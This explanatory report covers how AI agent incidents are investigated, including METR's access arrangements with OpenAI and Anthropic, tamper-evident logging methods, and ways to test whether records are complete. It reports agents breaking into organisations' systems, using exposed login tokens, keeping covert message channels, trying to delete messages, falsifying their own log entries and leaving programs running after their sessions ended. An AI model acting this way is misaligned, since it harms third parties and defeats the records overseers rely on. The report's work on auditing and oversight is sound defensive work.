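Shortly before its staff entered OpenAI's offices, METR had published a proposal for how incidents involving AI agents should be investigated. According to The Decoder, companies would keep systematic records of incidents in which agents acted against their developers' or users' intentions, and investigate the worst in depth. Independent researchers would lead those investigations or at least review them thoroughly. They would establish the facts of the misbehaviour, such as which models took part and which safeguards were active, then look for its cause in the models' training.

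METR's proposal called for more access than OpenAI gave. It wanted investigators to be able to run every model involved and search the training data with software for similar behaviour. For the most thorough investigations, it suggested removing parts of the training data to see whether the behaviour changed. METR accepted that a full investigation could take weeks or months and that a narrower one could give the public basic facts sooner. The investigation at OpenAI is easier to defend as a narrower first investigation than as a complete one. Six of its seven questions closely match questions in METR's proposal, but it did not cover the broader pattern or the training.

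Anthropic offered more generous terms a few weeks later. In July it had disclosed three incidents in which its Claude models broke into real organisations' systems during security tests. In September it announced a fourth, along with an agreement for METR to investigate all four.

| | METR's proposal | Investigation at OpenAI | METR's agreement with Anthropic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time | Weeks or months for a full investigation | Six days over three visits | Eight weeks, longer if both sides agree |
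| Records | Complete transcripts, or the environments needed to reconstruct events | About 1,300 transcripts, from dates OpenAI set | Wide-ranging, including transcripts from outside the period of the incidents |
| Staff | Interviews | Interviews with nine researchers | Employees may share confidential information |

Transcripts from outside the incident dates matter most for scope, because they let METR test whether Anthropic set the incident's boundaries correctly. Anthropic stated that it intends to give METR as much time as METR thinks it needs. This is a weaker commitment than the contract could have included, because an extension still requires Anthropic's agreement.

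The agreement proved useful before METR reported anything, because preparing to hand over transcripts led Anthropic to recheck its records. Anthropic had found the first three incidents by searching about 141,000 transcripts in which it believed Claude could have reached the internet. In August, while collecting transcripts for METR, its staff came across a set that the search had missed. That set contained a fourth incident, which dated from January and involved an early version of Claude Opus 4.6. As far as anyone can tell, the original count of three was an honest mistake.

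METR does not appear to have published its findings on the four incidents by early November 2026. It published a large report on Anthropic that month, but The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* notes that the report was separate from METR's work on the hacking incidents.

### Evaluators inside the company

An investigation that starts after an incident loses time to negotiation. OpenAI and the investigators reached their agreement 16 days after the last attack on Hugging Face. Companies can avoid this delay by embedding outside evaluators before an incident occurs. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed this in September 2026, and in October Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that a team from METR had begun to receive "employee-like access".

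*Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*, a Reuters story published by NDTV, reports that six METR employees have company hardware, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. Anthropic can't veto their findings on risks, incidents and practices, but it can require redactions in narrowly defined categories. METR can publicly question a redaction as long as it doesn't reveal the redacted material.

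METR is the only evaluator with access on this scale. Anthropic is setting up three tiers of access. Evaluators in the lowest tier, including SecureBio, a nonprofit that works on biological risks, do narrow investigations and need Anthropic's approval to publish. Those in the middle tier see more and can publish without approval, subject to redactions they can challenge. Reports from either tier could be described as the work of an "independent evaluator", so readers need to know the tier before deciding how much weight to give a report.

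Earlier in the week of Anthropic's announcement, Reuters reported that Anthropic and OpenAI wanted significant control over what outside reviewers could publish, because they feared leaks of trade secrets. The day before the announcement, METR proposed that developers allow private interviews with staff, timely publication, and openness about redactions and limits on access. UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access* reports that OpenAI has promised a similar approach to embedded evaluators. It also relays Anthropic's comparison of the evaluators to the inspectors whom regulators place permanently inside large banks. Unlike banks, Anthropic and OpenAI choose who inspects them, so the comparison makes the arrangement sound slightly more independent than it is.

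Anthropic wants its evaluators to hold no equity in the company and not to depend on it financially. By that standard, METR's refusal of fees counts in its favour. The credits from OpenAI are harder to judge because they gave METR no income, but its staff could not have done the work in the time available without them.

Giving evaluators more access has not always led to more public evidence. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) wrote *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* for METR under older terms that allowed Anthropic to veto the review or redact any part of it. Anthropic did neither, and the reviewers changed none of their conclusions. But they had seen only the company's internal risk report, so they had less material that Anthropic might have wanted to withhold.

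For METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), the researchers had extensive internal data, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence they found most informative. METR could still publish its main conclusions and list which important evidence it could and could not discuss. This work began before the embedded arrangement and was separate from it. METR could also disagree with Anthropic. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the models Anthropic had in July was low, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

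METR could reach and publish its own verdict, but outsiders could check little of the reasoning behind it. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, acknowledged this in a post quoted by ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He defended the redactions, saying the details were commercially sensitive and might show other developers how to go faster.

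Writing in a personal capacity in September, Cotra (2026) had argued against relying on opaque judgments of this kind in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*. She reasoned that there are no settled methods for measuring whether a powerful AI system might try to escape human control, so experts need to see the evidence and argue about it before anyone can develop sound standards. Her argument has less force for a count of files. Once both sides agree on what "opened" means, an examiner can report whether the figure is 200 or 900 with little judgement. The number also reveals nothing about how to train a model, so a company could not justify redacting it on those grounds.

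Embedded evaluators may still be poorly placed to produce that number, because NDTV reports that METR's team at Anthropic has no access to customer data. UA.News says instead that Anthropic can remove customer data from what METR publishes. On NDTV's account, if Anthropic were the payroll company's vendor, the METR team might notice that Claude tends to search employee files too widely, but it couldn't check whose files the Khan search returned. The payroll company would still have to negotiate access for its own expert.

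## Whether the records have been altered

An expert who has read the vendor's whole log still has to work out whether it is the log that the agent's software wrote in March. If it shows 200 file openings and the true number is higher, one of three things has gone wrong. The Khan request, which opened 31 files, shows the difference:

- Somebody changed a true entry later. The software recorded 31 files, and in April an engineer edited the entry to 1 or deleted it.
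- The software wrote a false entry at the start. It recorded 1 file when the server had returned 31, and nobody has touched the entry since.
- The software never wrote an entry, so the log contains nothing about Khan.

The count comes out too low in all three cases, but different evidence reveals each one. Integrity, the third premise, covers only changes made to records after they were written. Cryptography can detect those changes very reliably if someone set it up beforehand. It helps much less with false or missing entries, though customers may believe otherwise when a vendor advertises "tamper-proof logs".

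### Hashes and hash chains

A cryptographic hash function turns data of any length into a short string of fixed length, called a hash. SHA-256, a common one, produces 32 bytes. The same input always gives the same hash, and changing a single digit gives a completely different hash. Nobody has found a practical way to construct two inputs with the same SHA-256 hash, so a hash can serve as a fingerprint. If the payroll company noted the hash of the vendor's log on 31 March, its expert can hash the copy she receives in May and compare the two hashes. If they match, the log has not changed since then.

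Hashing the whole file again after every new entry would be wasteful. A hash chain avoids this by mixing the previous hash into the next one. With H for the hash function and + for joining two pieces of data, it looks like this:

```
h1 = H(entry 1)
h2 = H(h1 + entry 2)
h3 = H(h2 + entry 3)
```

The software stores each hash beside its entry. If an engineer edits entry 2, the entry no longer matches h2. If the engineer also replaces h2, h3 stops matching, and so on to the end of the log. *Authenticated Append-only Skip Lists* says this makes it very hard to rewrite a log's history without dramatic changes to the whole log.

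However, the changed hashes do not stop someone who controls the whole log from altering it. The vendor's administrators could edit entry 2 and recalculate every later hash in a fraction of a second. *BioFirewall* (2026), which describes a system for screening genetic designs made with AI agents, acknowledges this weakness. The same administrators control both the system's log and the program that verifies it. The chain therefore detects accidental damage and tampering by people without special privileges, but not a rewrite by an administrator.

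Cutting a log short is even easier. The first part of a valid chain is itself a valid chain, so deleting the last 300 of 500 entries leaves 200 that still pass verification. Changing the final entry is easy too, because no later hash depends on it.

Someone outside the vendor can remedy all of this by holding the latest hash and the number of entries. If the vendor had emailed the payroll company the 32-byte hash and the entry count of 500 at the end of March, the vendor could not hand over a log of 200 entries in May without the company noticing. The email would have revealed almost nothing about the entries' contents.

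### Merkle trees

Hash chains become unwieldy in long logs because proving that an entry belongs to the log means working through every later entry. In *Efficient Data Structures for Tamper-Evident Logging* (2009), Crosby and Wallach estimated that a chain might need 800 MB to prove that a randomly chosen event is in a log of 80 million events. Their prototype, which used a version of the Merkle tree (a tree of hashes), needed 3 KB.

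To build a Merkle tree, the software hashes each entry, then joins the hashes in pairs and hashes each pair, and repeats this until only one hash remains. That last hash is the root, and it serves as the fingerprint of the whole log. A log with eight entries gives this tree:

```
                     root
                /            \
           h1-4                h5-8
          /    \              /    \
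      h1-2      h3-4      h5-6      h7-8
      /  \      /  \      /  \      /  \
     h1  h2    h3  h4    h5  h6    h7  h8
```

Say the Khan request is entry 3, and the payroll company received the root in March. To prove that the entry belongs, the vendor gives the expert the entry itself and three hashes: h4, h1-2 and h5-8. She does the rest on her own computer:

1. She hashes entry 3 to get h3.
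2. She joins h3 to h4 and hashes the result to get h3-4.
3. She joins h1-2 to h3-4 and hashes the result to get h1-4.
4. She joins h1-4 to h5-8 and hashes the result to get the root.

If her root equals the one from March, the log contained entry 3 in March with exactly the same text. An edited entry would give her a different h3 and so a different root. The vendor could hide an edit only by finding two inputs with the same hash. She can do this check without seeing the other seven entries, which is useful if they concern other people.

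Doubling the number of entries adds one hash to the proof. Eight entries (2^3) need three hashes, and 1,048,576 entries (2^20) need 20. At 32 bytes each, 20 hashes come to 640 bytes.

A proof for one entry doesn't show how many entries there are. To check the figure of 200, the expert needs every entry so that she can rebuild the tree and compare its root with the one from March. This takes little computation, but the vendor has to show her everything.

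### Proving that a log has only grown

The root changes whenever the software adds an entry, so a root from March won't match the log in May even if nobody has tampered with it. The vendor has to prove that the May log contains the March log unchanged, with new entries only at the end.

Suppose the eight-entry log had only six entries when the payroll company received its root. That root was the hash of h1-4 joined to h5-6. To prove that the eight-entry log extends the six-entry one, the vendor supplies h1-4, h5-6 and h7-8. The expert rebuilds the old root from h1-4 and h5-6 and compares it with the one the company kept. She then rebuilds the new root from all three hashes and compares it with the log's current root. If both match, the first six entries are the same in both logs.

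*Certificate Transparency Version 2.0* (Laurie, Messeri and Stradling) defines this proof exactly and shows that it needs at most one more hash than the tree has levels. For a log of a million entries, that is at most 21 hashes, or 672 bytes.

Checking these proofs requires an old root, and they cannot reveal changes made before that root was computed. If the vendor's staff deleted 300 entries on 2 April and built their first Merkle tree on 3 April, every later proof would succeed, because the log has only grown since 3 April. Nian and colleagues make the same point about signatures, which cannot certify that nobody changed a record before it was signed. If the vendor sends a root every hour, its staff have at most about an hour to change an entry unnoticed, compared with up to a month if it sends one monthly.

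Somebody also has to check the log against its fingerprints. Crosby and Wallach warn that if the log's operator knows nobody will audit a particular fingerprint, changes to the entries behind it will go undiscovered. A payroll company that files the vendor's monthly email but never asks for a proof can't tell whether the entries have been changed, even though it has kept what it needs to find out.

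### One log for the customer, another for the regulator

A dishonest vendor could also keep two logs. It could send the roots of a log with 200 openings to the payroll company and the roots of a log with 500 to a data protection regulator. Each log would grow properly and pass every test described so far, so neither recipient would notice anything wrong until they compared roots.

Certificate Transparency faces the same risk. Websites prove their identity to browsers with certificates issued by certification authorities. If an authority issues a certificate for a bank's website to a criminal, the criminal can impersonate the bank. Certificate Transparency puts certificates in public logs built on Merkle trees, so that the bank can look for any it did not request. Laurie and colleagues acknowledge that a log's operator could evade the checks by showing different versions to different people,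 and that users therefore have to treat each log as a trusted third party. Users could expose this by comparing roots, a practice known as gossip, but the specification does not define how gossip should work.

In Crosby and Wallach's design, anyone who adds an event to the log must immediately pass the resulting fingerprint to independent auditors, who compare the fingerprints they receive and demand proofs that the versions of the log agree. Not every auditor has to check every fingerprint, as long as at least one honest auditor does.

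An outside party that collects a log's roots and checks each against the one before is often called a witness. The vendor's witnesses might be the payroll company, another customer and an accounting firm. If two of them hold different roots for the log at 500 entries, both signed by the vendor, they can prove that the vendor kept two versions. They can find this out without showing each other any payroll records.

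Certificate Transparency logs are public, so a bank can search them for its own name. The payroll company's agent traces are confidential, and witnesses who see only the roots cannot tell whether an entry is false or an opening is missing.

Another option is to publish the roots where everyone sees the same copy. *Agent Flight Recorder* (Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner, 2026) does this with a public blockchain, a ledger that many computers maintain together. The system groups an agent's actions into batches, builds a Merkle tree for each and publishes a 32-byte root that also depends on the previous batch. In tests on artificial workloads, the full system detected every case in which records were edited, deleted, reordered or split into two versions, with no false alarms. It added about 48 millionths of a second per action. Publishing the roots for 100,000 actions in batches of 100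 cost $2.30.

The blockchain holds only the fingerprints, so the vendor could still lose or withhold the log. Bindschaedler and colleagues consider a public blockchain worthwhile mainly when the two sides have not agreed in advance on a neutral party to hold the fingerprints. If they have, a timestamping service, which signs a fingerprint together with the time, may be cheaper and simpler. *A Black Box for Agentic Processes* (2026) lists several places to keep fingerprints, but points out that outsiders must still trust the operator if the fingerprints are in a log run by the operator's own organisation. For the payroll company, emailing the fingerprints to an accounting firm would probably be enough.

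### What signatures and attested hardware add

A digital signature identifies who vouched for a record. The vendor signs a root with a private key that only it holds, and anyone with the matching public key can check the signature. The payroll company then can't alter the log and blame the vendor, and the vendor can't easily deny signing the root.

Nian and colleagues grade the protection of a record from 0 to 3:

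- Level 0: anyone with access can change entries without detection.
- Level 1: the system lets nobody delete or reorder entries, but nothing cryptographic ties them together.
- Level 2: hashes link the entries.
- Level 3: signatures let an outsider verify the entries without relying on the original system.

The scale is useful for comparing products, but a vendor can reach level 3 by signing the log with its own key. The vendor could then rewrite the log and sign it again. If no outsider holds an earlier root, a signed log protects the payroll company well against tampering by others, but not by the vendor.

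Attested hardware is meant to limit what the vendor can do. It is a processor, or a protected part of one, that holds a signing key its owner is not supposed to be able to extract. The processor uses the key to certify which program it is running, so an expert could check that an approved logging program signed the March entries. Crosby and Wallach point out that the security of such systems depends on protecting the hardware from someone with complete physical access to it. The vendor has that access. Crosby and Wallach prefer requiring the log's operator to prove its good behaviour to outsiders, because this rests on simpler assumptions.

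Attestation also does not verify that the information the program received is true. If the agent's software falsely reports to the approved program that the server returned one file, the processor will still sign an entry for one file. Every method in this family works from the text it is given, so a hash is valid whether or not that text is true.

| Method | True entry changed later | False entry at the start | Entry never written |
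|---|---|---|---|
| Hash chain that only the vendor holds | Detects changes by people who cannot recalculate the chain | No | No |
| Hash chain or Merkle tree, with an earlier fingerprint held outside | Detects changes to anything the fingerprint covers | No | No |
| Witnesses who compare fingerprints | The same, and also detects different versions for different people | No | No |
| Signature | Detects changes by anyone without the key | No, but identifies who signed it | No |
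| Attested hardware | Detects changes by anyone who cannot break into the hardware | Only if someone replaced the logging program | Only if someone replaced the logging program |
| Separate record by another party | Detects changes that make the two records disagree | Detects it if the other record is accurate | Detects it if the action passed through the other party's system |

### Why the agent's software should not be the only writer

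In *Hearsay*, Dai, Yang and colleagues (2026) tested whether a hash chain detects false entries. They added a hash chain to the record kept by aider, a programming agent, and then made aider's software write false entries as it ran. In 14 runs the software left out one of the model's replies, and in 14 others it added a sentence that the model had never produced. All 28 records passed the hash chain's verification.

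They also examined 16 widely available frameworks for running agents and found none that kept a record an outsider could check without trusting the framework. Three kept an append-only log written by the framework itself, and the other 13 kept no such log. Language models made these judgements from the source code. Two models from different companies agreed on 15 of the 16, but no people checked this particular result.

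Reading a record closely is a poor substitute for comparing it with a second record. When the researchers changed one item in each of 115 records, panels of three people caught only 37% of the altered copies and wrongly flagged 10% of the originals. The changes were small and careful, as a real forger's presumably would be.

The method that worked was a separate ledger, which Dai and colleagues kept outside the agent's software at two points the software could not avoid: its calls to the model and its actions on the surrounding system. They then compared the ledger with the agent's record, counting entries missing from the record as omissions and entries found only in the record as fabrications. In a test whose rules they had fixed beforehand, the comparison caught 64 of 66 alterations and raised no false alarms on 84 clean records. On other records in five formats, it caught 109 of 115.

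This is strong evidence for keeping a second record, but the researchers ran the ledger themselves and had no stake in what it showed. If the vendor ran both the agent and the ledger, its staff could alter both. The payroll company's own file server log would be a better second record. If the vendor rented its model from another developer, that developer's copy of the prompts could serve as a third. In the *Hearsay* tests, the model provider's stored copies of the calls matched the ledger byte for byte.

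Zhao and colleagues describe a hypothetical case in which an agent's log is hash-chained and signed, passes verification and lists three external emails with attachments. The company's mail gateway, which a different team runs, shows four from the same account. The cause of the mismatch is unclear from these records. The agent may have sent the extra email outside its logged route, the log may have lost an entry, or a person may have been using the account. If the payroll company's file server showed a 201st file opened by agent-01, the company would face the same uncertainty until it established who else could use that account.

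Zhao and colleagues also prove that signatures, hash chains and outside fingerprints of the agent's own entries cannot show that nothing is missing, because leaving out an action changes none of them. They advise buyers who are offered "tamper-proof logs" to ask which record the agent does not write. Their proof assumes that whoever writes that second record is outside the audited party's control and records accurately. In a dispute, the payroll company might want to edit its file server's log, for example to hide how broad the agent's permissions were. It would be fairer for each side to send the other its roots, so that neither could quietly revise its records.

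Companies also have to keep the log out of the agent's reach. In their investigation at OpenAI, Wijk and colleagues found some falsified entries, all on a small scale, in about 7% of the traces they examined. An agent that can write to its own log, or control the software that does, may be able to corrupt the evidence before any human has a reason to tamper with it. Sending each entry to a separate computer, where the agent's account can't edit or delete it, protects the entries already sent but doesn't guarantee later ones. Following earlier work by Schneier and Kelsey, Bindschaedler and colleagues accept that once an attacker controls the machine where the agent runs, no logging system can guarantee that new entries from it are trustworthy.

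Even if the agent can't change a log, a vendor's engineer may be able to edit it, and a single disk failure can destroy it. Having several parties keep records guards against these problems. The payroll company's file server helps protect against tampering by both the vendor and the agent, because the vendor doesn't run the server and the agent needs permission only to read employee files, not to change the server's log.

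### Cost, and what survives without a log

Vendors might object that this checking and signing would slow their agents down. Nian and colleagues tested that objection while arguing more broadly that agents should be auditable. They set five conditions for a sound audit: the record must show what the agent did, the context in which it acted, whether it complied with policy and who was responsible, and outsiders must be able to trust the evidence. They treat integrity as the foundation because an examiner can't rely on a record that someone may have changed. Only two of the earlier approaches they reviewed offered cryptographic or similar protection against tampering.

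The speed test used Aegis, a program that intercepts each tool call before it runs. Aegis checks the call against a policy, then allows it, blocks it or holds it for a person to review, and writes a signed, hash-chained record of the decision. Across 1,000 calls, the median delay was 8.3 milliseconds, and 99% of calls were delayed by no more than 23.1 milliseconds. At the median, a payroll run with 300 tool calls would take about two and a half seconds longer in total, while a single model response typically takes between 1 and 30 seconds. Aegis also blocked all 48 attacks in a prepared set and wrongly stopped 1.2% of 500 harmless calls. It recorded which agent made a call more reliably than it recorded the chain of people and agents behind the request.

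Speed is therefore a weak excuse for leaving records unprotected, though the evidence has limits. Nian and colleagues built Aegis and the other tools in their paper, and they call for independent replication. They examined only open-source projects, while the payroll company's vendor sells a commercial product. They also have not yet audited a single working system from beginning to end.

Their scan of six well-known open-source agent projects produced 617 security findings, of which the scanner rated 269 as critical and placed 134 in its highest confidence tier. Nearly two-thirds of the findings concerned tools that don't check the input the model sends them. Such weaknesses could undermine a log, but the findings don't show that any records were altered or missing. Automated scanners also raise many false alarms. When the team scanned OpenClaw, an open-source AI assistant, automatic sorting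 classed 615 of 680 initial findings as probably false, mostly because OpenClaw deliberately gives its extensions broad powers. That rate may not apply to the six projects, but it is a good reason not to treat 617 as a count of confirmed flaws.

Nian and colleagues also studied what an examiner can recover when the logs are gone. Their method hides a faint statistical pattern in each agent's choice of words. An examiner with the right key can later use the pattern to identify which agent wrote which part of a text. With four to six agents working together, the method attributed about 82% to 87% of the text correctly. After the researchers removed every label identifying the agents, agent-level attribution fell to between 21% and 25%, compared with at most about 4% for other methods.

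The vendor would have to switch the pattern on before the incident, so a customer that discovers in April that its March logs are missing would be too late to ask for it. Even if the pattern had been on, it might show the payroll company which of two agents wrote a report about the Khan files, but not how many files either agent opened.

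## Whether the records cover the whole incident

Suppose the vendor sends the payroll company a log with 200 entries, and its fingerprint matches the one the company filed in March. Nobody has changed the log, but it may still leave out part of the incident. The openings may have begun in February, or the vendor's search may have missed a second agent. Completeness, the fourth premise, is usually harder to show than integrity, because an examiner needs another record of the same events to see what is missing.

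The attack on Hugging Face is a useful case because Wijk and colleagues measured how much of the agents' activity their traces covered. Coverage was poor at first, and OpenAI later gave them more than four times as many traces.

### Dates and search terms

The investigation's terms covered 26 June to 13 July, but OpenAI's technical report, published the same day as the investigators' report, describes related activity as early as May. On 12 May an agent in a training run left a note in Artifactory, the shared package store, asking other agents to upload a protein database file it couldn't reach. On 13 May other agents found notes like this and began adding their own. That same day, an agent looking for the file used a Hugging Face login token (a string that works like a password) that somebody had exposed on the internet. On 26 May agents used six more exposed tokens to create a repository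 on Hugging Face.

OpenAI has no evidence that the activity on 26 May was connected to the attack that Hugging Face disclosed in July. But a count of agents that used other people's Hugging Face tokens would have to start about eight weeks before the July attack. The two periods are also linked because, according to OpenAI, the agents that started a new message board on 8 July had been trained while the earlier board was in use.

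An examiner can test a date limit by asking for records from before and after it. If the payroll agent opened a normal number of files each day in the last week of February, 1 March is a plausible start date for the incident. If it opened as many files on 1 March as on 15 March, the vendor probably started the count partway through the incident.

OpenAI's own search went well beyond the dates it had set for the investigators. According to CNA's *OpenAI alerts more than 100 groups about rogue AI agent activity*, by October it was searching roughly 50 petabytes of data (50 million gigabytes) and expected the review to take months. By 26 September it had notified more than 100 organisations of unauthorised activity by its agents, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI's rogue AI problem grows as more than 100 organizations receive warnings* (2026). California's attorney general counted 80 incidents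 when the state sued OpenAI, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. These figures neither contradict the 700 agents in the August report nor form a running total with it, because the first counts organisations notified, the second counts incidents and the 700 are agents in a single attack.

Search terms can narrow the records of an incident as much as dates do. OpenAI assembled the investigators' first 285 or so traces by searching for signs of steps it already knew the attackers had taken, such as mentions of Hugging Face's internal systems or of the weaknesses they exploited. Such a search is good at finding more agents that took those steps, but it could easily miss an agent that only built tools for the others.

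For the last visit, OpenAI ran one simple search of ExploitGym traces dated 7 to 13 July, looking for the board's location followed by "zz", the letters agents put at the start of their messages. The search returned 1,196 traces, 1,074 from HPIM and 122 from GPT-5.6 Sol. Combined with the earlier set of 285, the total was about 1,300, so roughly 100 of the earlier traces did not match the new search.

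One advantage of a simple search is that outsiders can work out what it would miss. This one would miss agents that never touched the board, agents working on other exercises and any other model. The payroll company should likewise ask the vendor for its exact search terms and the number of traces it searched. A search for "agent-01" would miss a second agent that had opened copies of the same files through another account.

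### Other channels and interrupted runs

A search can't find activity that was never recorded, or that was recorded somewhere nobody thought to look. The investigators' copy of the message board came from one section of Artifactory, which contained about 20 million files and folders. About 1.2 million of these had names beginning with "zz". With an OpenAI researcher's help, the investigators examined the other 18.8 million and concluded that they were not deliberate messages.

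But agents had other ways to communicate. They created folders in at least one other section of Artifactory, wrote in the descriptive fields attached to stored items, and requested web pages with invented names, which Artifactory then stored. The investigators missed the use of descriptive fields when they searched for alternative channels, and discovered it only through a separate search for deleted messages. Agents also exchanged files through an outside service and through datasets on Hugging Face.

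OpenAI estimated that the main board carried at least 95% of the unauthorised communication through Artifactory. The investigators' understanding was consistent with this estimate, but they had not investigated it carefully. They thought channels outside Artifactory had carried only a small minority of the relevant communication.

Some traces were also incomplete. Each agent worked in a container, a closed-off software environment. When a container was reset, the agent's memory and trace both went back to an earlier state, but messages the agent had already posted stayed on the board. One agent found messages it had written but did not remember sending.

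Other traces apparently ended while the agent was still running. The investigators found one message posted 30 minutes after its author's trace ended and another posted two hours after. A third message was posted about three and a half hours after the trace ended, by a background program that the agent had started. The investigators could not tell whether the agent was still running by then or only its program. They also did not know why a large fraction of the runs ended at about the same time early on 12 July.

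In the payroll case, any files that a script opened after the agent's trace ended would appear only in the file server's log.

### Tracing messages to their authors

The investigators checked their traces against the message board. The board was a good yardstick because its contents came from Artifactory's storage and the traces from OpenAI's records of each run, so a trace could go missing without taking its agent's messages with it. The test works like this:

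1. Draw 100 messages at random from the board, leaving out fragments of files.
2. Search every trace for the tool call that wrote each message, and try other methods if the first search fails.
3. If the call doesn't turn up, look for the author through other clues, such as the name it used on the board.
4. Divide the number of messages traced by the number drawn.

A perfect search of a complete set of traces would find an author for 100% of messages. A message with no identified author suggests that a run is missing or that the search has failed.

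The investigators began on 29 July with about 80 traces. They asked for more and received about 200, bringing the total to roughly 285. On 3 August they sent OpenAI a proposal for much broader data, but said they could proceed without it if their report explained the gaps. OpenAI chose to have them proceed without it because collecting all the data would have taken substantially longer.

The investigators ran the test during their second visit, drawing 100 messages. Fifteen concerned the attack on Hugging Face, and the investigators could match only three of those to an author in their set. In their 7 August draft, they warned that the 285 traces appeared to contain a minority of the attack. OpenAI searched more closely for the same 15 authors and found six. For a larger check, it drew 2,000 messages and narrowed them to about 300 that were very clearly about the attack. It matched 25% of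 these and estimated the true share at roughly 30%, since its search had missed some. On 12 August, it sent the investigators this result and invited them back to study a more complete set.

Before the test, the investigators could say only that they were unsure how complete their data was. The test gave both sides an estimate, which OpenAI confirmed with its own larger sample. It seems to have achieved what the proposal of 3 August had not.

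Using the final set of about 1,300 traces, the investigators checked another 100 messages, this time on any subject. They matched 93 to the exact tool call and six more to an agent in the set but not to a specific call, mostly because of resets or traces that ended early. They could not find an author for the remaining message. They concluded that the agents in their set were responsible for well over 95% of the board's activity, and that the traces captured a bit over 90% of it. A separate estimate, based on the timing of the resets, put the activity lost to resets at 3% to 4%. Working with the fuller set also led the investigators to the falsified entries.

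### How far to trust the percentages

The last column of the table is own arithmetic, using the standard exact method for proportions, and does not come from the investigators.

| Traces in the set | Messages tested | Traced | Share | 95% interval (own arithmetic) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| About 285 | 15 about the attack, first search | 3 | 20% | 4% to 48% |
| About 285 | The same 15, closer search | 6 | 40% | 16% to 68% |
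| About 285 | About 300 about the attack | About 75 | 25% | 20% to 30% |
| About 1,300 | 100 on any subject, traced to the call | 93 | 93% | 86% to 97% |
| About 1,300 | The same 100, traced to the call or the agent | 99 | 99% | At least 95.3% (one-sided) |

The interval shows which true shares are reasonably compatible with the sample. In the sample of 15, three messages were traced. There would be only a 2.5% chance of tracing three or more if the true share were 4.3%, and the same chance of tracing three or fewer if it were 48.1%. With 15 messages, the true share could therefore plausibly be anywhere from hardly any to nearly half. OpenAI's sample of 300 narrows this to a range of about ten percentage points.

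The intervals account for chance in drawing the sample but not for mistakes in the search. The result for the 15 messages rose from three to six only because OpenAI looked harder; the sample and the traces stayed the same. A low score may therefore reflect a poor search as well as a poor dataset.

For the final set, the important question is how low the true share could be, so a one-sided bound makes more sense. Let q be the share of messages whose authors are missing from the set. The chance of drawing at most one such message in 100 is the chance of drawing none plus the chance of drawing exactly one:

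```
(1 - q)^100 + 100 × q × (1 - q)^99
```

This falls to 5% when q is about 4.7%, so the lower bound is 95.3%. The investigators' phrase "well over 95%" fits their best estimate of 99%, but it is slightly stronger than this sample alone can support. The board had about 63,000 messages that were not files, and 4.7% of them would be nearly 3,000.

If a problem occurs in a fraction q of cases, the chance that an examiner finds none in a sample of n is (1 - q)^n, which drops to 5% when q is about 3/n. Finding none in 100 cases is therefore compatible with a true rate of up to about 3%. Wijk and colleagues ran some of their early searches for particular behaviours on only 10 to 30 traces. Finding no example in 30 would still be compatible with a rate of about 10%, or 28 of the 285 traces they then had.

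The payroll company could use the same rule. Say the vendor has 40,000 traces from March and the payroll company's expert has time to read 300 chosen at random. If none of the 300 shows an agent opening payroll files without a reason, the true rate could still be 1%, or 400 traces. She would do better to search all 40,000 for file openings, then read a random sample to find out what the search misses.

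Records that include a high share of the messages can also miss a larger share of the agents. If another 100 agents had each posted one message on the Hugging Face board, they would add about 8% to the 1,200 known agents but only about 0.16% to the messages. A random sample of 100 messages would have an 85% chance of including none of theirs. Agents that only read the board would not appear in the sample. OpenAI's "zz" search could pick up a trace of an agent that only read the board, if OpenAI kept that trace.

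### What a sample from the board cannot reach

Every message in the test came from the main board, so the test could not have included messages sent any other way. If the agents had sent another 70,000 messages through a private chat service, the investigators could still have traced 99 out of 100 messages in the test. A larger sample would not have helped, because they could have traced every message on the board without learning anything about the chat service.

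The investigators searched their traces for other channels and found several, but OpenAI had selected most of those traces because they mentioned the board. An agent that communicated only through another channel could be missing from both the board and the traces. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* reports a separate episode in which outside researchers found roughly 17,000 posts by agents on a dormant German wiki. A sample drawn from Artifactory could not have included any of those posts.

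OpenAI's copy of the board may also be missing messages that agents deleted. Agents had administrator permissions on the cluster that ran Artifactory by 19 July, and OpenAI copied the board on 20 July. In the traces they had, the investigators saw agents try to delete messages but saw no attempt succeed. They thought it unlikely that deletions had materially changed the board, though they had no traces from the later break-in.

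A network log could reduce this blind spot if it recorded connections whether or not the agents reported them. An examiner could list every outside address the agents contacted and ask what each was for. Even if she couldn't read the messages, she would learn that a channel existed.

### Estimating what both records missed

An examiner who has two incomplete records of the same events can use their overlap to help estimate how many events are missing from both. Biologists use this method, called capture–recapture, to estimate how many fish are in a lake. They catch some fish, mark them and put them back, then check what proportion of a second catch is marked.

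Suppose the payroll company's file server sometimes stopped logging in March because its disk was full, so its list of openings also has gaps. The vendor's list has 200 openings, each of a different employee's file. The file server's list has 180, and 150 openings appear on both lists.

| | On the file server's list | Not on the file server's list |
|---|---|---|
| On the vendor's list | 150 | 50 |
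| Not on the vendor's list | 30 | Unknown |

The file server logged 150 of the vendor's 200 openings, or 75%. If it logged the same proportion of all openings, its 180 entries are 75% of the total:

```
estimated total = 200 × 180 / 150 = 240
on at least one list = 200 + 180 - 150 = 230
on neither list = 240 - 230 = 10
```

The vendor's figure of 200 would then be about 40 too low. The company can identify 30 of the missing openings from its own server, but the other ten are only an estimate, and it can't tell which openings they were. Accounting for chance alone, the 95% range for the total is about 232 to 248, so about two to 18 openings could be on neither list.

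The examiner has to match the lists correctly. If she overlooks 15 matches because the two systems record times differently, the overlap falls to 135 and the estimate rises to 267. She must also count the same thing on both lists, in this case files rather than tool calls.

The method also assumes that the lists are independent, meaning that being on one list doesn't change an opening's chance of being on the other. Accidental losses often roughly satisfy this assumption. If the vendor lost half its entries at random, it would list 100 openings, of which about 75 would match the file server's list, and the estimate would still be 100 × 180 / 75 = 240.

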